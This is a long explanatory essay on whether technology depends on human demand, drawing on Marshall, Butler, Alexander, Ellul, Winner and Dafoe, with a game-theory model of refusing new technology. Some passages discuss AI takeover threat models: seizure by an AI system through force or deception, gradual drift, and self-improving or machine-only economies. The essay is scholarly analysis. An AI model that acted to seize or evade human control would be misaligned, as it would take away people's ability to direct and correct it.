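# Does Technology Depend on Human Demand? The Case Against a Technological Takeover, and the Replies

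## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Scholars have long disagreed about whether people direct the development of technology or mostly adapt to it. One argument that people direct it is that technology depends on human demand. On this view, people design, make, buy and repair machines because they want what the machines do, so technology cannot carry on without them. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler and the present-day essayist Scott Alexander have both written versions of this argument. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a harder test of it than earlier machines were, because AI systems now do some work that used to require people, including part of the design of better AI.

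### From a lithium mine to a journey

An electric-car battery is a convenient example of what "demand" covers. A driver buys a car to get around. To build it, the carmaker buys cells from a battery maker. The battery maker buys cathode active material, the powder that forms a cell's positive electrode, from a chemical company. The chemical company buys refined lithium, and the refiner buys from a mine. Nobody along the chain wants cathode powder for its own sake. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Global EV Outlook 2026* put the batteries that went into electric vehicles in 2025 at 1.2 terawatt-hours, more than seven times the figure for 2020.

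Economists call the spending at the end of such a chain final demand. It buys goods and services that people want for their own sake. The orders further up the chain are derived demand, which is demand for inputs that arises from demand for what they help produce. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall used bread as his example of something that satisfies a want directly. People want a flour mill or an oven only because it helps make bread.

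Marshall also worked out how to calculate the one kind of demand from the other. Suppose a knife consists of one blade and one handle, and ignore the cost of joining them. Let P(n) be the price at which n knives find buyers, and B(n) the price at which makers will supply n blades. The most that anyone will offer for each of n handles is then

H(n) = P(n) − B(n)

If people lose interest in knives, P(n) falls, and once it drops below B(n) a handle is worth nothing to a knife maker. This is a small-scale version of the demand argument. But Marshall warned that the calculation holds only while nothing else disturbs the other parts of the problem, and that such curves are useful in practice only near the market's existing equilibrium. A world with no human demand is very far from any existing equilibrium, so the formula illustrates the argument but cannot prove it.

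It is also not obvious where the chain ends. Travel is often a derived demand itself. *Transportation as a Derived Demand*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, gives the example of commuting, which happens because workers live in one place and their jobs are in another. For a commuter, the chain continues to whatever the wages buy. The wants of people other than drivers also count. The IEA expects tighter emission and fuel-economy standards, along with falling relative costs, to increase electric-car sales. The Korean battery maker LG Energy Solution reported operating earnings of more than $400 million in 2024, but according to the IEA it would have lost about $650 million without American tax credits. "Human demand" therefore has to include what people want as voters and officials, because those wants are a good part of what keeps this industry going.

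Demand also figures in explanations of where inventions come from. The demand-pull explanation is that inventions arise because buyers want them, while the technology-push explanation is that advances in knowledge make an invention possible and people find uses for it later. The lithium-ion battery partly fits both. Sony introduced the first commercial lithium-ion cells in 1991, and the first car to run on such cells, the Nissan Prairie Joy, came in 1997. Demand from drivers cannot explain the invention of a product that was already on sale, so from the carmaker's side this looks like push, though a buyer of early portable electronics might have seen it as pull. Later changes look more like pull from the car market. Manufacturers put cooling plates between cells and removed the modules inside the pack, which let them store more energy in the same space.

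The IEA reported in February 2026 that portable electronics' share of battery demand fell from nearly half in 2015 to less than 5 per cent in 2025, when electric vehicles accounted for more than 70 per cent. An industry can therefore come to rely on demand quite different from the demand that helped to establish it.

### Origin, dependence and control

People who say that technology "depends on human demand" may mean any of three things. The origin claim is that technology arises from human demand. In a typical example from EBSCO's reference article *Technological determinism*, companies develop drugs because people want treatments, whereas nobody falls ill because a drug exists. The dependence claim is that technology would stop if human demand stopped. The control claim is that people collectively steer technology, so its overall direction reflects what they want.

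*Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), describes how interchangeable parts, components so uniform that any one of them fits any copy of the product, first appeared in France and then independently in England. The system failed to catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or market stimulus. It succeeded in America, mainly because the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. This history fits Dependence, since the technique failed where nobody would pay for it, but it fits Origin less well, at least in its demand-pull form, because the technique appeared twice in places without a market for it.

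In the opposite case, a technology could arise from human demand but no longer depend on it. Suppose a company builds a fully automatic battery factory to serve drivers, with machines that mine their own lithium and repair one another. The drivers later stop wanting batteries, but the factory keeps running.

The claim about control can be false even when the other two are true. Heilbroner argued that in a market economy, buying and selling govern both the introduction and the spread of new techniques, yet people experience the result as if some outside process had thrust it on them, "in a manner as indifferent as it is imperious". No one has chosen the sum of the purchases, though each one had a willing buyer. People can also control a technology they didn't set out to create. Chemists may find a drug by accident, for example, and a legislature may still decide who can have it.

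### The argument in steps

A technological takeover is a state in which the development and use of technology no longer respond to what people want. Below is the demand argument against one, stated as fairly as possible, with the main reply beside each premise.

1. People develop technology because somebody wants what it does. (This is the origin claim. The reply is technology push: inventions appear when knowledge allows them, and the wants come afterwards.)
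2. Technology needs labour, materials, energy and research to keep running and improving, and it gets them only while people pay for the final product. (This is the dependence claim, and it faces two replies. One is the machine-only economy, a model economy in which machines produce everything and use all the output to maintain and multiply themselves. The other is the self-improvement loop, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.)
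3. People will keep the income and property with which to pay. (The reply is that the human ownership share, the fraction of an economy's productive wealth to which people hold enforceable claims, could shrink until their spending hardly matters.)
4. People can refuse a technology they do not want. (The reply is competitive selection: groups that adopt a more powerful technology displace those that decline it, or force their hand.)
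5. What people buy is a fair guide to what they want. (The reply is the collective trap, in which each person uses a product because others do, though most would prefer that nobody used it.)
6. So technology will go on responding to what people want, and a takeover is unlikely.

The first premise contributes least because it is about the past, and a thing can outlast the reason someone made it. The control claim is not listed as a premise because the other premises are supposed to establish it by showing that there are paying customers who can refuse and whose agreement means something. The argument needs premises 2 to 5 to all hold, so it is more fragile than it sounds in conversation, and on its own it supports less confidence than any one of its premises. Someone who gives each of the four a 90 per cent chance of holding, and treats them as independent, should put only about 66 per cent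 on all of them. People could still keep control by other means, such as law, if a premise failed, so the remaining 34 per cent is not the chance of a takeover.

The third premise is easy to overlook, but Marshall's theory gives a reason to take it seriously. His main illustration of derived demand was human labour. Builders want plasterers because buyers want houses, and he noted that plasterers lose bargaining power if builders can do without plaster or get the work done tolerably well by others. By the same reasoning, workers depend on customers just as machines do. Most people can buy things because someone pays for their work, so a machine that does the work more cheaply leaves them with less to spend, even if the whole system still exists to serve customers.

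How much the argument achieves also depends on the kind of takeover. In a takeover by seizure, an AI system, or a group of people using one, gains power by force, theft or deception against the will of everyone else. Refusing to buy offers little protection, because whoever seizes a factory or a data centre does not need the owner to sell. The dependence premise could still help, since the seizer may need human workers and suppliers afterwards. In a takeover by drift, people gradually hand over decisions, jobs and property. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, but in the end people's wants no longer make a difference. Demand exists throughout most of this process, so to exclude drift, the argument has to show that demand stays effective. The premises about spending power, refusal and what purchases reveal are meant to show this.

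### Two views of what drives technology

Technological determinism is a family of views which hold that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Heilbroner defended a moderate version. He thought that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, with the steam-mill after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity, because people in every age are limited by what they know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful steam engine requires large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. Heilbroner also held that a given technology imposes a certain kind of workforce and supervision on the society that uses it. He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from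 William James. He conceded that the sequence applies only to societies interested in developing such technology, and that rewards and public policy affect which fields advance. A determinist of this sort can accept that technology depends on human interest, but doubts that people have much choice about the order in which technologies arrive or, until they build stronger public institutions, about the consequences.

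The opposing view is that social groups shape technology. Its best-known form, the social construction of technology, goes back to Pinch and Bijker's *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, which treats a working machine as the outcome of negotiation between groups that understand it differently. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and anti-cyclists among the relevant groups. According to *The Social Construction*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, John Dunlop offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration, but it won because it turned out to be fast. Some writers draw a sweeping conclusion from cases like this. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*,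 a strong example, describes technical change as a field of choice and conflict in which nothing is historically necessary. Even if that is right, it falls short of the control claim, because the article attributes the shaping to engineers, corporate planners and interested parties, not to people in general. Klein and Kleinman (2002) make the same objection from inside the field in *The Social Construction of Technology*. They argue that the approach tends to treat groups as equals who all take part, and so misses those whom others kept out.

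### What different kinds of evidence can show

The three claims need different tests. Inventions that appeared before anyone wanted them count against the claim about origin. Cases in which most people wanted a technology stopped, had a fair chance to stop it, and failed count against the claim about control. The claim about dependence is harder to test because it concerns what would happen if human demand ended, which no economy has experienced. The nearest real cases are only partial tests. Many producers of cathode material have sold at a loss since 2023, the IEA found, and many are still adding capacity. Evidently, part of a supply chain can keep growing for some years when its customers don't pay enough to cover its costs, presumably because investors or governments expect to benefit later. But investors and government officials are also people with wants, so the case doesn't show that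 production can continue without human demand.

Only theory can address the full version of the dependence question. An economic model can show whether an economy without human buyers is coherent and under what assumptions it would grow, but not that those assumptions will come true.

Statistics are better suited to the question of how technologies originate. Researchers can compare sales with patents across many industries to see whether invention follows the market. But successful inventions also create markets, so a correlation between sales and patents doesn't show which came first.

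History provides detailed cases of technologies that were refused or failed, and a single good counterexample can refute a universal claim. The case of interchangeable parts, for example, refutes the idea that every technique that works will spread wherever it appears. Explaining the cases is harder. Heilbroner admitted that when we reason about technical sequences, we easily slip from "after" to "because of". Case studies also depend on whom the historian thinks to look for. Klein and Kleinman point out that Pinch and Bijker first explained the bicycle mainly through two groups of potential riders, while Bijker's later account gave manufacturers a larger role and added Parliament and advertising.

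Experiments and surveys can provide evidence on whether people's purchases show what they want. An experimenter can offer people money to give up a product, either alone or together with everyone around them, to separate liking the product from fear of being the only one without it. The results cover existing products and short periods. Surveys can cover technologies that do not yet exist, but respondents risk nothing by their answers and may not know what they would do.

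We can observe which companies, investors, governments and customers set the direction of AI now, and whether anyone has managed to slow it. But today's systems run on chips, electricity and money that people provide, so we cannot tell from their record how systems that did not need those people would behave.

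## The argument that machines exist only while people want them

### Samuel Butler for and against

Samuel Butler stated the demand argument, and attacked it, within a few years of reading Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In 1863, while living in New Zealand, he sent the letter "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper there. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints it in full. Butler wrote that natural selection determines which plants and animals last, and that usefulness to people does the same for machines. His example was the watch, which descended from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century. He wrote that if everyone came to use watches, clocks would die out as the early reptiles did.

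Butler did not find this reassuring. He granted that machines would fare very badly if mankind disappeared, since they need people even to reproduce. But he added that this holds only until machines can reproduce by themselves, and that people would like nothing better than machines that could. Human demand might therefore lead people to build machines that no longer depend on it.

The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine. If that is impossible, Butler says, this proves that our servitude has already begun. He equates being unable to give something up with being ruled by it, and much of the later debate is about whether he is right to do so.

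Samuel Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a hidden country whose people destroyed their more advanced machines long ago. Three chapters present *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Its writer says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, because no class of living things has ever advanced so quickly.

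In the next chapter, *The Machines*, he has an objector make the demand argument. The objector says machines will always work for our advantage, because any machine that stops serving people as expected is "doomed to extinction". On this view, machines owe their existence and progress to human wants, so they must always remain our inferiors. The author replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He thinks that if people lost every tool, all their clothing and all knowledge of mechanics at once, all but a few would be dead within six weeks, so people need machines as much as machines need people. He also lists people who already spend their working lives looking after engines: stokers, colliers, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships.

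A spade is powered by the food its digger eats, but a steam engine burns its own fuel, so machines have already stopped relying on muscle. They might also stop relying on people to make them. To the objection that machines have no reproductive system, the author replies that red clover can reproduce even though (he says) only the bumblebee can fertilise it. He counts the bee as part of the clover's reproductive system, and people as part of the machines' in the same way.

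The comparison with clover supports the demand argument more than he intended. Bees visit clover for food, and a plant that offered none would leave no seed. Over many generations, the tastes of bees therefore influence clover's traits, although no bee has any plan for clover. The dependence claim is true in this case, but the control claim is false, at least if control involves deciding.

Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, sorts the treatise and the answer to it into nine arguments. Most concern whether machines could become conscious. These don't bear on the demand argument, because a machine might keep running without people even if it weren't conscious. Atmore considers the argument about parasitism central. According to this argument, people and machines at first keep each other going, but people become so dependent, and their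 technologies so autonomous, that the relationship is no longer symmetrical.

Butler's evidence for the break is weak. The stokers and colliers did toil for the sake of engines, but the engines also needed them. The more workers a machine needs, the more people can stop it, so an engine that needed none would have been better evidence.

The last of the three chapters, also headed *The Machines*, has an odd passage about who could stop the machines. An engine driver can stop his train whenever he pleases, but he pleases to do so only where others have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys because his employers provide his food and warmth. The author asks whether there is any spontaneity in "those who drive the driver", but the novel's narrator leaves out the answer, which he found obscure. The control claim depends on that answer. If the employers run trains to suit the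 passengers, demand controls the railway, but if competition from a rival line leaves them no choice, it may not.

Only one Erewhonian seriously defends machines, and he does so by denying that they are separate from people. A machine, he says, is an extra limb that a person keeps outside the body. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. In Atmore's reading, machines can't encroach on human territory because they make up that territory. The defence probably began as a separate newspaper article. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalls a second article that treated machines "from a different point of view" and became the basis of a few pages of the novel.

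If machines are human limbs, fearing a takeover by machines is as confused as fearing a takeover by one's own legs. But we call something a limb partly because its owner moves it. Train passengers do not steer the train, and it is hard to see whose limb a machine would be if nobody directed it. The definition therefore assumes the human control that the argument should establish. The defender also concedes that only millionaires have the full set of limbs. "Human demand" has the same defect, because market demand reflects how much money people spend rather than how many people want something.

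The Erewhonians side with his opponent. After years of arguing over a washerwoman's mangle, they agree to destroy all the inventions of the previous 271 years. Civil wars then nearly ruin the country. Atmore calls it moot how seriously Butler meant this, but both positions have had later defenders.

### Why the first firms had to sell to people

Scott Alexander gave the demand argument an economic form. He imagined an "ascended economy", in which business gradually moves out of human control until it has no connection with people. In his example, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with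 robots and the chief executive with management software, and each change increases profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials from place to place, and the economy keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

Alexander then gave a reason why nobody would bring this about on purpose. At the start there are people and no firms, so the first firms must sell to people. Later firms can sell to those firms, and so on up the chain. Each founder needs existing customers, and every chain of customers leads back to something a person wants.

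A closed loop has no human customer. Suppose one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses the robots to produce steel, and each trades only with the other. A rich person could pay to set this up, but Alexander could not see why anyone would. He thought ownership works the same way. One fund may own another that owns a company, but the chain of shareholders should end in human beings. He wasn't sure of this step and asked his readers whether it was right.

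The argument resembles a proof by induction. It starts with a firm that serves people and claims that each firm added keeps the link to people. But it covers only the founding of firms, and firms can change customers later, as the battery company did when it went from cars to trucks. Partial loops of trade between firms are common. Steelmakers buy machinery that contains steel, and the makers of that machinery buy steel. The loop isn't closed because some of the steel goes into cars and refrigerators for households. If household orders fell to zero, the remaining trade would be a closed loop, and no one would have needed a motive to create it.

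Such a remnant could keep going only if each round of production yielded at least as much as it used up, which is possible in economic models under certain assumptions. The owners would also have to leave it alone, but people who own a steelworks that makes nothing they want have good reason to close it or change what it makes. So Alexander's hesitant point about shareholders matters more than his point about the first customers.

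Alexander also allowed for exceptions, such as a loop that forms by accident. He mentioned two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was listed at more than $20 million. But an asking price uses no steel or power, whereas an accidental loop in production would have to get materials from people who expect payment. He admitted that he couldn't judge the odds for anything as complicated as a whole economy, and noted that one such loop might be enough.

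Small errors could also add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the final customer, and each layer wants something slightly different from what the layer below wants, the mine may end up serving nobody. As a rough illustration, suppose each layer preserves 99 per cent of the fit with what people want, and nothing corrects the loss. The fit after a hundred layers is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If each layer preserves only 95 per cent, the final fit is less than 1 per cent.

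That result depends mostly on the assumption that nothing corrects the loss. Carmakers test the cells they buy and send back the bad ones, and cell makers do the same with their powder. Errors can therefore accumulate only where buyers fail to notice them or have no reason to care. Alexander's own example was a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could profit from the time light takes to travel between the two markets. The platforms would have paying customers, but he was not sure whose needs they would serve.

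People might also create non-human buyers deliberately. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. He thought this fairly harmless as long as such buyers are poor, since if they account for only 0.1 per cent of the preferences that guide the economy, human beings still account for the rest. But their share could grow. A fund with no one to feed or house can reinvest most of its income, and if its wealth grew 5 per cent a year faster than everybody else's, it would go from 0.1 per cent of total wealth to half in about 140 years.

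Having paying human customers does not guarantee control either. Alexander described a ride-hailing program with no company behind it, which takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a small share to anyone who supplies computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to shut down the service it would have to arrest the drivers and passengers. The program would depend on demand at every moment, since its passengers could end it by no longer using it. But the citizens who wanted it gone might not be its passengers, and so would have no such power. Alexander did not ultimately expect an ascended economy. He thought a superintelligent AI was more likely to emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

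### From past demand to continuing demand

Both Butler's objector and Alexander reason from how machines came about to what they will go on doing. But what starts something may not be needed to sustain it, as a fire can burn long after the match that lit it has gone out. Demand brought a great many machines into existence, and the inference works only if they also need demand to keep operating.

A machine depends on human demand when people supply something it cannot run without, do so only in return for what they want, and are able to stop. A Victorian steam engine met all these conditions. Colliers and stokers worked for wages, customers' money paid those wages, and workers or customers could withdraw. A fully automatic battery factory would need nothing from people, so their displeasure would not affect it. An electricity grid is a harder case because it does need people's work and money,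 but if they withheld these for a week, water pumps and hospitals would stop along with the grid. Demand for the grid continues because ending it would now do people too much harm.

### Autonomy through dependence

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, built a theory on cases like the grid. His subject was "technique", which covers efficient methods, including police work and propaganda as well as machinery. He argued that each technique makes another necessary. Industry produced big cities, which needed planning. Life in them became intolerable for most people, so they needed mass amusements, and this led to the film industry. Mass production required organised distribution, which required organised labour, and in time the state had to coordinate it all. Ellul concluded that nobody can alter one part of the system without altering the whole. He compared human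 beings to a slug put into a slot machine, which starts the process but takes no part in what follows.

Some of Ellul's examples weaken his own argument. To build an oil port at Lavera, the French had to meet the requirements of international shipping, with a channel deep enough for tankers of more than 30,000 tons, special docks and reservoirs. Buyers' demand for cheaper fuel seems enough to explain the port, even if its design looks like a case of technology forcing people's choices. Ellul himself says that the port was meant to supply the French market, and that doing without one cost about three dollars more per ton of crude.

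Bread is a harder case for the demand argument. Ellul takes it from the historian Sigfried Giedion, who found that mechanised bakeries failed at first because living dough needs more pauses and precautions than a machine process easily allows. Manufacturers then tried to change the bread to suit the machines, and they succeeded only when the public's taste changed as well. Marshall used bread as an example of a good that satisfies a want directly, yet in this case producers helped to alter the want. People bought a loaf they had come to like, so its sales are poor evidence of what they would have chosen beforehand.

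Ellul also protects his thesis from counterexamples. He says that when a state interferes with technology on moral or theoretical grounds, it has no effect or does harm. He classes any other interference as political technique, so it is merely one technique combining with another. On those terms, no law could count as people steering technology, however well it worked.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made a more careful case in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He accepted that people choose some technological changes and that markets influence which inventions appear, but he was interested in how much a choice commits people to. Anyone who settles on a means to a result must also provide "the entire set of means to the means". A car requires factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Winner wrote that whenever he switched on his electric typewriter, he was voting for everything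 that the power company Consolidated Edison had built.

A society that relies on such networks becomes afraid to disturb them. Winner borrowed the medical term apraxia, an inability to perform coordinated movements, to describe a whole technical system stopping or falling into chaos when one important link fails. His examples were the 1965 blackout on the American East Coast and the 1973 energy crisis. Fear of such breakdowns makes maintenance a moral duty and makes interference by non-experts look malicious. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for a related tendency of large systems to become harder to redirect as they grow.

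People can get into this position through their own choices. Winner retells the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolts, reindeer herders who took up the snowmobile to make herding faster and more efficient. Those who adapted badly became unemployed, which had never happened in their culture before, or went to work for wages. Families came to need washing machines, telephones and chain saws, and an egalitarian community very quickly became a hierarchy. None of the buyers had asked for that hierarchy when they chose snowmobiles. Winner argued that when no one foresees a technology's side effects, the people who lose out usually realize they have a stake in the matter too late to do more than ask for compensation.

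In Winner's theory, human demand keeps the technological network running, but people can't withdraw that demand. He therefore does not dispute that technology depends on people, and he uses this dependence to argue against the claim that people control it.

### Directing what one cannot do without

The obvious reply is that people can direct things they depend on. A city cannot turn off its water supply, but over ten years it can change where the water comes from, how clean it must be and who runs the works. Winner's imperative is conditional, and people who have chosen one means to a result may later choose another. His typewriter needed electricity, but the argument did not require the electricity to come from coal. Butler's opponent of machines predicts anarchy if people give up steam power suddenly, which does not rule out replacing it gradually.

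Dependence on a technology can largely be dependence on the people who run it. A stoker can strike for better terms, and in the energy crisis of 1973 governments restricted the supply of oil. Everybody else may suffer a serious loss of control in such cases, but the control remains in human hands. Winner compares dependence on technology with Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master becomes dependent on the slave and the slave gains the upper hand. But slaves have purposes and can act on them, which no machine could do when Winner was writing. The comparison would suit a system able to pursue aims and refuse instructions much better than it suits a power grid.

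The reply is less convincing where people lack an alternative or the time to build one. They also need to understand what they are changing, since an engineer who can't tell which valves matter will sensibly leave them all alone. Winner reports a common view among critics of technology that large systems are too complex for the people who supposedly control them to understand.

### Coevolution

Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for some 40 years, thinks we overrate deliberate design. In *Are We Losing Control?* he uses the term "digital creationism" for the belief that every aspect of a technology results from somebody's decision. He takes a Darwinian view, in which software engineers are agents of mutation. Their work depends more on the programming languages, libraries and tools they have inherited than on their own intentions, and the surrounding culture strongly influences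 whether it spreads. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy existing boats, but nobody copies a boat that sinks on its first voyage or two, so one could say that the sea fashions the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have fashioned Facebook more than its engineers did.

In Butler's letter, too, machines were selected for their usefulness to people. Lee adds that technology also changes people. Facebook alters its users, who then alter Facebook. Demand is then partly a cause of technology and partly its product, and the origin claim describes only the first of these. Users also share the responsibility, because Lee thinks quite different software might have emerged if they had been happy to pay for social networking.

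Lee answers the question in his title by saying that we never had control and so cannot lose it. His evidence, mostly analogy and personal experience, does not establish this. He ranks the influence of tools above that of deliberate decisions without measuring either. Mutations occur whether or not they will be useful, whereas engineers aim at usefulness and discard many failures before anyone else sees them. Lee also calls it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything, but people can exercise control through legislatures and courts without everyone taking part. He ends by saying that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker, which concedes that we have some control. He would direct some of those nudges at users, for example by educating them, because a change at any point in a loop can affect the rest.

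Alain's example of the boats suggests another limit to the demand argument. A fisherman may care most about comfort, but if comfortable boats sink, builders will have only the uncomfortable ones to copy. Buyers' wants shape machines to the extent that buyers determine which designs survive. When the sea or a rival fleet eliminates some designs, buyers can choose only among the rest.

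## How competition limits what people can refuse

Rivalry between fishing fleets is a small example of competitive selection, which is the main reply to the premise that people can refuse a technology they do not want. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, stated the reply in general terms in *On Technological Determinism* (2015).

### Kinds of determinism, and a matter of scale

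Dafoe observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss claims they think are naive. He uses the term for a family of claims that should be considered separately, and he discussed several of them in a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

One idea is technological politics, in which people pursue political aims by building things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters. Another is Thomas Hughes's technological momentum, as in American cities that are hard to change because builders laid them out for cars. A third, which Dafoe takes from Langdon Winner, is that unintended consequences push societies one way and then another. A fourth is that some long-run trends seem unaffected by any particular person's decisions. The best known is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in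 the number of transistors on a chip.

Technological politics, unintended consequences and long-run trends bear differently on the claim that people collectively steer technology. Technological politics is compatible with control, but by whoever commissions projects such as the boulevards. If unintended consequences dominate, nobody is in control, but there is no fixed path either. Only the long-run trends, which Dafoe most wanted to explain, suggest a direction that people would have trouble changing.

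He noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on how closely they look. Those who study the meetings and discarded designs behind a single machine find people making choices, while those who compare centuries find people constrained. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He compares the scholars to three people studying water. One explains ripples by the wind, another explains them by thrown stones, and the third observes water around the world and finds that its level follows the Moon. The first two would be wrong to dismiss the third, but the third still has to explain how the Moon could move water.

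The comparison is imperfect because a technological trend consists of human decisions, whereas a tide isn't made of ripples. Moore's law lasted as long as it did because engineers worked to keep it going. So a determinist has to explain why so many separate decisions push technology in the same direction.

### Pressure from armies and markets

Dafoe calls his explanation military–economic adaptationism. Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. Its neighbours must then adopt the technology too, or lose land, trade and people to that group. After enough time, most of the groups that remain are adopters. A famous argument against determinism is that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

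He presents this as a special case of a broader theory, in which ways of living compete at several levels and culture or personal taste may decide the outcome at the lower levels. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. Technologies meet all three conditions, none of which requires the fastest-spreading variant to be good for anybody.

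Groups usually prepare for competition before it defeats them. Governments imagine a war and prepare for it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same point about AI, arguing that states compete out of a need for security rather than a wish to dominate. A defence ministry's order for a weapon is real demand, but the ministry might gladly cancel it if its rivals cancelled theirs.

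Dafoe takes his British example from Hughes. Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its ideas about democracy, until they became too expensive around the time of a world war (the First in Dafoe's paper, the Second in his interview). It then moved towards a national grid. Dafoe's main example is Tokugawa Japan, which gave up firearms for about two centuries until American steamships arrived in 1853.

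Heilbroner had already described the economic half of this mechanism, calling the spread of technology through a market system "automatic". Suppose ten mills make cloth at £10 a bolt and sell it at £11. A machine lowers the cost to £8, and the first mill to install it sells at £9.50. The others lose 50p on every bolt if they match that price, so they buy the machine or close. Once all ten have it, competition brings the price down to about £9, and each owner earns £1 a bolt, as before.

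The direction depends on relative costs. If wages were so low that hand-made cloth cost £7, nobody would buy the machine, and Heilbroner noted that cheap labour and slavery tend to hold back machinery. He thought a socialist economy that set out to minimise costs would behave in much the same way as a capitalist one. But he limited his determinism to periods when technical change is strong and public control of it is weak. He thought laissez-faire beliefs had kept nineteenth-century governments from softening the effects.

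The case of the mills shows that producers can lose the power to refuse even when nobody forbids refusal. It does not refute the demand argument, because customers got cheaper cloth, and their wants overrode those of mill owners and hand weavers.

Competition between states is harder to measure, but Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, attempted it with 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. In their model, a government chooses a level of support, s, for a new technology. Established firms lobby against it and consumers lobby for it, but all of them want the country to withstand foreign threats. The government ends up choosing the s that maximises

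3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

Here g_f is what firms get from the technology, which falls as s rises, and g_c is what consumers get, which rises with s. V is the value of being able to face a foreign challenge, and it counts three times because government, firms and consumers all care about it. The competitiveness of the international system is τ = p/γ, where p is the chance of a dispute and γ measures how widely countries differ in strength. A higher τ makes governments support the technology more, because a small improvement is more likely to decide who backs down when rivals are closely matched.

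The data fit the model. Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption. This timing supports a causal reading but doesn't prove it. The finding is also about the speed of adoption, so it doesn't show that nobody could have refused for good. In the basic model, consumers want the technology and established firms resist it, so foreign rivalry helps the public to get its way. Milner and Solstad say that these roles could be reversed, and some consumers may well oppose a technology that some firms favour. In that case, foreign rivalry would work against what the public wants.

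### Two villages and a bay

Suppose two villages fish the same bay from small boats, and each could buy a trawler. If neither does, each scores 3 on a scale of how well off its people are. If only one buys, it takes most of the fish and scores 4, leaving the other with 1. If both buy, they overfish the bay and must still pay for fuel, so each scores 2.

| | If the other village refrains | If the other village adopts |
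|---|---|---|
| A village that refrains scores | 3 | 1 |
| A village that adopts scores | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the neighbour does, a village gains 1 by adopting: 4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1. Game theorists say that adoption dominates. Both villages therefore buy trawlers and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3. Each purchase had a willing buyer, but neither village wanted the outcome. Anyone who judged the villagers' wishes by their orders would conclude that they wanted a bay full of trawlers. (In real markets, the shipyard profits, which gives it a reason to lobby against any ban.)

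If the villages agree on a penalty f for owning a trawler, and someone enforces it, an adopter scores 4 − f beside a neighbour that refrains and 2 − f beside one that adopts. Refusing scores 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is better in both if f > 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, adopting scores only 2.5 or 0.5. Both villages then refuse and score 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

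The penalty has to apply to both villages. If only one has such a law, its neighbour buys a trawler and the law-abiding village scores 1, worse than the 2 it would have had in open competition. A country that bans a useful weapon on its own is in the same position. People can still refuse in these situations, but only together and with some means of enforcement. States have no authority above them to provide it.

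### When refusal becomes easier

The pressure to adopt a technology depends on how large an advantage it gives. In this example an adopter gains 1, so a penalty must exceed 1 to deter adoption. If a trawler brought a gain of only 0.1 over a rowing boat, a small fine or even disapproval would be enough.

People can also change the advantage a technology offers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) objects that commercial potential is far from intrinsic to a technology. He thinks it plausible that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, without a direct ban.

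Verification matters because a penalty deters only those who expect to pay it. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the fine in the bay must exceed 2, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10. A trawler in a harbour is easy to spot, but Bostrom thought it would be exceedingly difficult to prevent every breach of a ban where surveillance is limited and the technology needs neither rare materials nor large plants. He added that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may work despite a few breaches, but that a single breach could be fatal with machines that copy themselves in the wild.

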